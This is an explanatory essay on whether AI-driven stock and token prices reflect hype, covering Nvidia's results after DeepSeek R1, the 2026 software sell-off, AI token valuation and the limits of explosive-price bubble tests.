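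Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. Taboga calls this an example of the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases demand so much that total consumption rises. Investors may have correctly expected each token to need less computing power but underestimated how many tokens people would buy.

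On 17 November 2026, NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October, up 103% from a year earlier. Net income rose from $31.9 billion to $65.3 billion. This $33.4 billion increase in quarterly net income is larger than the $29.5 billion a year that the January 2025 fall implied. The company expects revenue of about $130 billion in the next quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

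These results are strong evidence against the forecast that chip demand would fall. They do not show how R1 affected Nvidia, because nobody knows how many chips the company would have sold without R1. The right benchmark for Nvidia's results would be analysts' forecasts from 24 January 2025, the last trading day before the crash. Similarly, the later profits of companies exposed to ChatGPT do not show how ChatGPT affected them.

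The results also cover only a short period. At a 5-point gap, the first two years of cash flow make up 9% of a company's value, so most of what investors feared could still happen, for example if chip sales slump in 2030. And if investors had seen a 34% chance of a collapse, they already thought a good outcome was more likely, so getting one can't prove them wrong.

Nvidia's sales also depend on its customers' own forecasts. Cloud companies buy chips because they expect people to pay for AI later. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, give a condition for that spending to pay off:

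annual AI revenue ≥ investment / useful life + running costs + r × capital invested

Goldman Sachs estimates that AI investment will total about $765 billion in 2026. If the equipment lasts five years and investors require a 9% annual return, that investment has to bring in about $222 billion a year on top of running costs. If the equipment lasts only three years, it has to bring in $324 billion a year. Until Nvidia's customers earn that much from AI, Nvidia's revenue is better evidence of what they believe AI is worth than of what it is actually worth.

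The revenue figures themselves are also in question. US regulators have begun an early-stage inquiry into Nvidia's accounting, which could end without charges, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*. Dina (2026) reported in *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* that Nvidia's shares sank 14% during that slide. The chief executive had also resigned, so it is hard to tell whether the drop reflects weaker expectations for chip demand.

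### Two views of the software sell-off

Investors who sold software shares in February 2026 reasoned that companies would stop paying for much of their software because an AI model could do the same work directly, or employees could have it write the programs they needed. Kahn (2026) presents this argument and the case against it in *Wall Street is convinced AI will kill SaaS*. Vivek Arya, a Bank of America analyst, called the selling "indiscriminate" and "overblown". Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that AI agents would use existing software instead of replacing it.

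Economic theory partly supports both views. The economist Oliver Hart points out that AI makes it cheaper for software companies to adapt their products to each customer, which gives customers less reason to build their own. But some vendors profit by making it costly to move data elsewhere, and that gives customers a reason to leave. A customer could also threaten to build its own software just to get a lower price.

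Software companies might therefore keep their customers but lose much of their profit. Something similar happened to American printers after desktop publishing arrived in the 1980s. The number of commercial print shops rose to a record 62,000 in 1995 because the business had become easier to enter. Competition then reduced profit margins, and the industry consolidated.

In the sell-off, Salesforce's shares fell 43% between the start of the year and 22 June. With a starting discount rate of 9% and expected growth of 4% a year, a fall that large requires the gap between the two to widen from 5 points to 8.8. If the discount rate didn't change, expected growth fell to almost zero. By 17 November the loss had shrunk to about 27%, which implies expected growth of about 2%.

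Salesforce's results so far are much better than that. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* that quarterly revenue rose 13% to $11.63 billion, above the $11.47 billion that analysts expected. Acquisitions may account for some of the growth, since Salesforce had just completed its $3.6 billion purchase of the customer service company Fin.

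Salesforce expects revenue growth of 8% to 10% in the next quarter, and the middle of that range is about $125 million below analysts' forecasts. Exchange rates may explain up to $50 million of the difference. It also expects revenue already under contract to grow by 9%, compared with the 11% analysts had hoped for. The shares fell more than 10% in after-hours trading on 2 December.

ServiceNow's results followed a similar pattern. In August, *AI Isn't Eating SaaS* (Sirois, 2026) cited strong quarters at both companies as evidence against the fear that AI would replace SaaS. In October, ServiceNow again beat revenue forecasts and raised its target for AI sales, but its shares fell 19%. *ServiceNow Tumbles 19% as Slower Contract Growth Overshadows Raised AI Target* (Moadel, 2026) attributed the drop to slower contract growth.

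Investors have good reason to care more about contracts than about current revenue. Suppose customers sign three-year contracts, a third of which expire each year. If 10% of customers leave when their contracts expire, the company loses only about 3% of its customers in the first year, and its revenue for that year falls by even less. Growth from new customers could easily hide the loss.

Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, told analysts that customers' subscriptions were "durable" and that the company had lengthened its contracts. Longer contracts may reflect customers' confidence in the product, but they also mean fewer customers can leave in a given year, so it takes longer to find out whether the subscriptions are durable.

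| View | What should happen | Salesforce in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces software | Customers leave at renewal, then revenue falls | Revenue still growing, contract growth slower than hoped |
| AI agents use software | Revenue and use of AI features both rise | Revenue up 13%, use of AI products accelerating, according to Benioff |
| Competition lowers margins | Revenue holds up, profit falls | Net income down from $2.09 billion to $2.03 billion |

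The third row is weaker evidence than it looks. Salesforce's adjusted earnings per share, which leave out some costs, were 20% above forecasts, so the lower net income may reflect items such as acquisition costs. But free cash flow was $1.47 billion, below the $1.94 billion analysts expected.

These figures make rapid replacement look unlikely, but slower growth or lower margins remain plausible, so the first reaction could have been partly right. James Cortada, a historian of information technology whom Kahn interviewed, notes that companies took most of a decade to move from their own servers to the cloud. If they abandon packaged software at a similar pace, very little of that change will appear in ten months of results.

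### What an AI token pays its holder

Shares give their owners a claim on profits, but most AI tokens do not, so there may be no cash flow to compare with the price. In Wang and Chen's table of earlier technology booms, the lesson from crypto is that some exciting technologies never produce assets with cash flows.

The researcher therefore has to read the rules of each token. If a token pays its holders part of the fees from a service, the usual valuation formula applies. Many tokens instead pay rewards to people who lock them up for a time. If those rewards are newly created tokens, they resemble a share split more than a dividend. When everyone locks up their tokens and receives 10% more, each person still owns the same fraction of the total.

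Some tokens are useful because a marketplace accepts them as payment. A simple estimate of their total value is:

value of all tokens = annual spending with the token / times each token changes hands in a year

If customers spend $100 million on a marketplace's AI services in a year and each token changes hands 20 times in that year, the marketplace needs only $5 million worth of tokens. Any value above that depends on people holding the token because they expect to sell it for more.

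The rally in AI tokens after ChatGPT's release is hard to justify on fundamentals. The ten tokens Ante and Demir studied gained roughly 36% in two weeks. To justify that gain for a payment token, expected spending would have to rise by 36% too, or people would have to hold each token for longer. But nobody needed a token to use ChatGPT, which OpenAI offered on its own website. An investor could reasonably have expected general interest in AI to help the tokens' marketplaces as well, but a researcher should look for evidence of customers and fees. If a token pays its holders nothing and has no use, it is worth only what the next buyer will pay, so its entire price counts as hype under the definition used here.

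### Testing for explosive prices

When cash flows are hard to estimate, researchers sometimes look for signs of a bubble in the price itself. If investors pay more than an asset is worth because they expect to resell it, the excess has to keep growing, or holding the asset would not be worthwhile. The price should therefore accelerate. The standard test estimates a regression such as:

x_t = μ + δ × x_(t−1) + Σ φ_j × Δx_(t−j) + u_t

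Here x_t is the price on day t, μ is a constant, Δx_(t−j) is an earlier daily change, and u_t is the unexplained part. If δ is 1, the price is a random walk, which moves up or down from its current level. If δ is above 1, increases compound. With a δ of 1.01, a $1 deviation grows to $2.70 in 100 days.

Economists usually run this regression to test whether a series returns to its average, which requires a δ below 1. A bubble test is right-tailed, so only estimates far enough above 1 count as evidence of a bubble. To date the start of a bubble, the researcher runs the regression on an initial period, adds one day at a time, and records when the test statistic first crosses a threshold.

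A test for explosive price growth can give false alarms if it assumes constant volatility and volatility changes. Suppose the standard deviation of a share's daily returns is 1% for two years and then rises to 4%. Over a month of 21 trading days, the standard deviation rises from about 4.6% to 18%. An 18% gain in a month is then quite ordinary, but it is about four standard deviations by the standards of the first two years, so the test may mistake it for explosive growth.

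Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, developed a version of the test for explosive prices that allows volatility to change. They applied it to 12 large technology and chip companies and compared it with a standard test from 2011. For 2022 to 2026, the standard test found explosive prices at 11 of the 12 companies, and the new test found them at six. For 2018 to 2020, the standard test found them at ten of 11 companies, and the new test at one.

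The standard test signalled a bubble in Nvidia from June to November 2023, but Sarkar and Wells attribute that signal to volatility. In their own charts, an Nvidia episode runs from January to August 2024, although in their discussion they place it between November 2023 and September 2024. They find particularly strong episodes at Alphabet, from October 2025, and TSMC, from September 2025. Both were ongoing when the data ended, as was one at the memory-chip maker Micron. The Nasdaq index as a whole showed no bubble between 2020 and 2026.

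The findings for individual companies are less certain than the dates suggest:

- **The threshold is lenient.** Sarkar and Wells set it so that a random walk would cross it about 10% of the time. With 12 independent companies, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 72%. They reduce this risk by requiring the signal to last two months.
- **Steady growth may be enough.** With 1,000 days of data, the estimate of δ has to exceed only about 1.0007. If the test uses prices and not their logarithms, a share that rises smoothly by 19% a year would pass.
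- **The confidence intervals are wide.** Among the 12 companies, only Micron's 95% interval for δ lies entirely above 1. The intervals for Alphabet and TSMC include an ordinary random walk.

The dates also fit poorly with the DeepSeek crash. According to the test, Nvidia's bubble had ended by September 2024, but the share price reached $147 in November and did not fall 17% until the following January.

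Sarkar and Wells consider the Nvidia result convincing because the episode began after surprisingly strong earnings in November 2023 and intensified after the next report in February. But the price should also behave this way if investors were correctly responding to higher profits, and the test can detect acceleration but not its cause.

### When real technology looks like a bubble

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, show why this is a serious problem during a technological boom. They start from a standard approximation for the logarithm of a share price:

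log price = constant + log dividend + T + B

T is the value of the extra dividend growth that a new technology will bring, and B is the bubble. If the technology adds g₁ to growth next year, g₂ the year after and so on, then:

T = g₁ + ρ × g₂ + ρ² × g₃ + …

The discount factor ρ is about 0.97 a year for US shares, so a bubble B has to grow by a factor of 1/ρ, or about 3%, each year. T grows at the same rate until the extra dividends begin, because each year brings those dividends one year closer. For example, if the technology will add 2 percentage points to annual growth for ten years, starting ten years from now, T rises from about 0.13 today to 0.18 just before the boost. During the wait, no test based on the price alone can distinguish T from B.

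Chen and colleagues simulated share prices that contained such a boost but no bubble. A standard bubble test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time gave one in 93% of the simulations when applied to prices with the trend removed, and in all of them when applied to the ratio of price to dividends.

They then estimated how much of the Nasdaq's price could be explained by productivity, investment in information technology and patents, and tested the remainder. The remainder was explosive during the internet boom, from December 1999 to March 2000, but not during the AI rally of 2020 to 2025. Among individual companies, Tesla and Apple still showed signs of a bubble. Sarkar and Wells found none at either company in the AI period, so the results depend heavily on the choice of method.

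The adjustment can also hide a real bubble. High share prices make it easier for companies to invest and file patents, so part of the bubble may look like technological progress. Evidence of a bubble that remains after the adjustment is therefore convincing, but a negative result shows only that no explosive part remained. The estimated link between technology and prices also changed over time in both booms, which makes the AI result less reliable.

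A boom followed by a crash doesn't necessarily mean investors made a mistake. Wang and Chen summarise a 2009 model by Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi in which investors learn how productive a new technology is. At first only a few companies use it, and their prospects are very uncertain, but investors can spread that risk by holding many other shares. Good news at this stage raises prices. As the technology spreads, its success or failure starts to affect the whole economy, so diversification no longer helps. Investors then demand a higher return, and prices fall.

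A share price can rise and then fall even when investors use all available information and the technology works. Suppose a company is expected to pay $5 a share next year, with growth of 4% and a discount rate of 9%. Each share is worth $100. Good news about the technology raises expected growth to 5%, and the price climbs to $125. When the technology's risk spreads to the whole economy, the discount rate rises to 11%, and the price drops to $83.

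Pástor and Veronesi's model mainly predicts that technology companies' shares should move more closely with the whole economy as the technology spreads. A researcher could test this for AI companies. If their share prices fell without this closer link to the economy, and their profits did not disappoint, the model's explanation would be much less appealing. Even if the model fits a particular boom, it does not prove that investors were rational, since careless buying could produce the same rise and fall.

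### Why every test of hype also tests a valuation model

Wang and Chen review these methods and conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the market. They think overpricing is most likely among private model developers, AI applications with little profit and speculative data centres, while revenue better supports the prices of large chip companies. They propose a set of tests but do not run them, so their conclusion is an informed judgement rather than a new finding.

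One of the proposed measures shows the basic difficulty. It is the logarithm of the price minus the logarithm of the estimated value, and it always combines two things:

measured hype = true hype + error in the valuation model

The researcher sees only the total, so they cannot tell whether investors overpaid or the model used too high a discount rate. This is Eugene Fama's joint-hypothesis problem, and it applies to every method here. An explosive-price test relies on fundamentals following a random walk, and Chen and colleagues' version relies on patents and investment measuring technology correctly. Better data reduce random error, but researchers still need a model.

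Using a range of reasonable assumptions at least shows how much the valuation depends on them. If next year's cash flow is $5 per share and the discount rate r exceeds the growth rate g by 3 to 7 percentage points, the share is worth between $71 and $167, so a price anywhere in that range is weak evidence of hype.

Price changes around a launch are easier to judge than price levels, because errors that stay the same before and after the launch cancel out. Suppose the launch raises forecasts of cash flow by 2% in every year. The company's value then rises by 2%, whether the gap between the discount rate and the long-term growth rate is 3 points or 7. If the share price rises by 10%, the rest of the increase must come from faster long-term growth, a lower discount rate or hype. To explain it without hype, the gap would have to narrow by about 0.2 points if it started at 3, or 0.5 if it started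 at 7. The researcher can then ask whether anything investors learned from the launch could reasonably have changed their expectations by that much.
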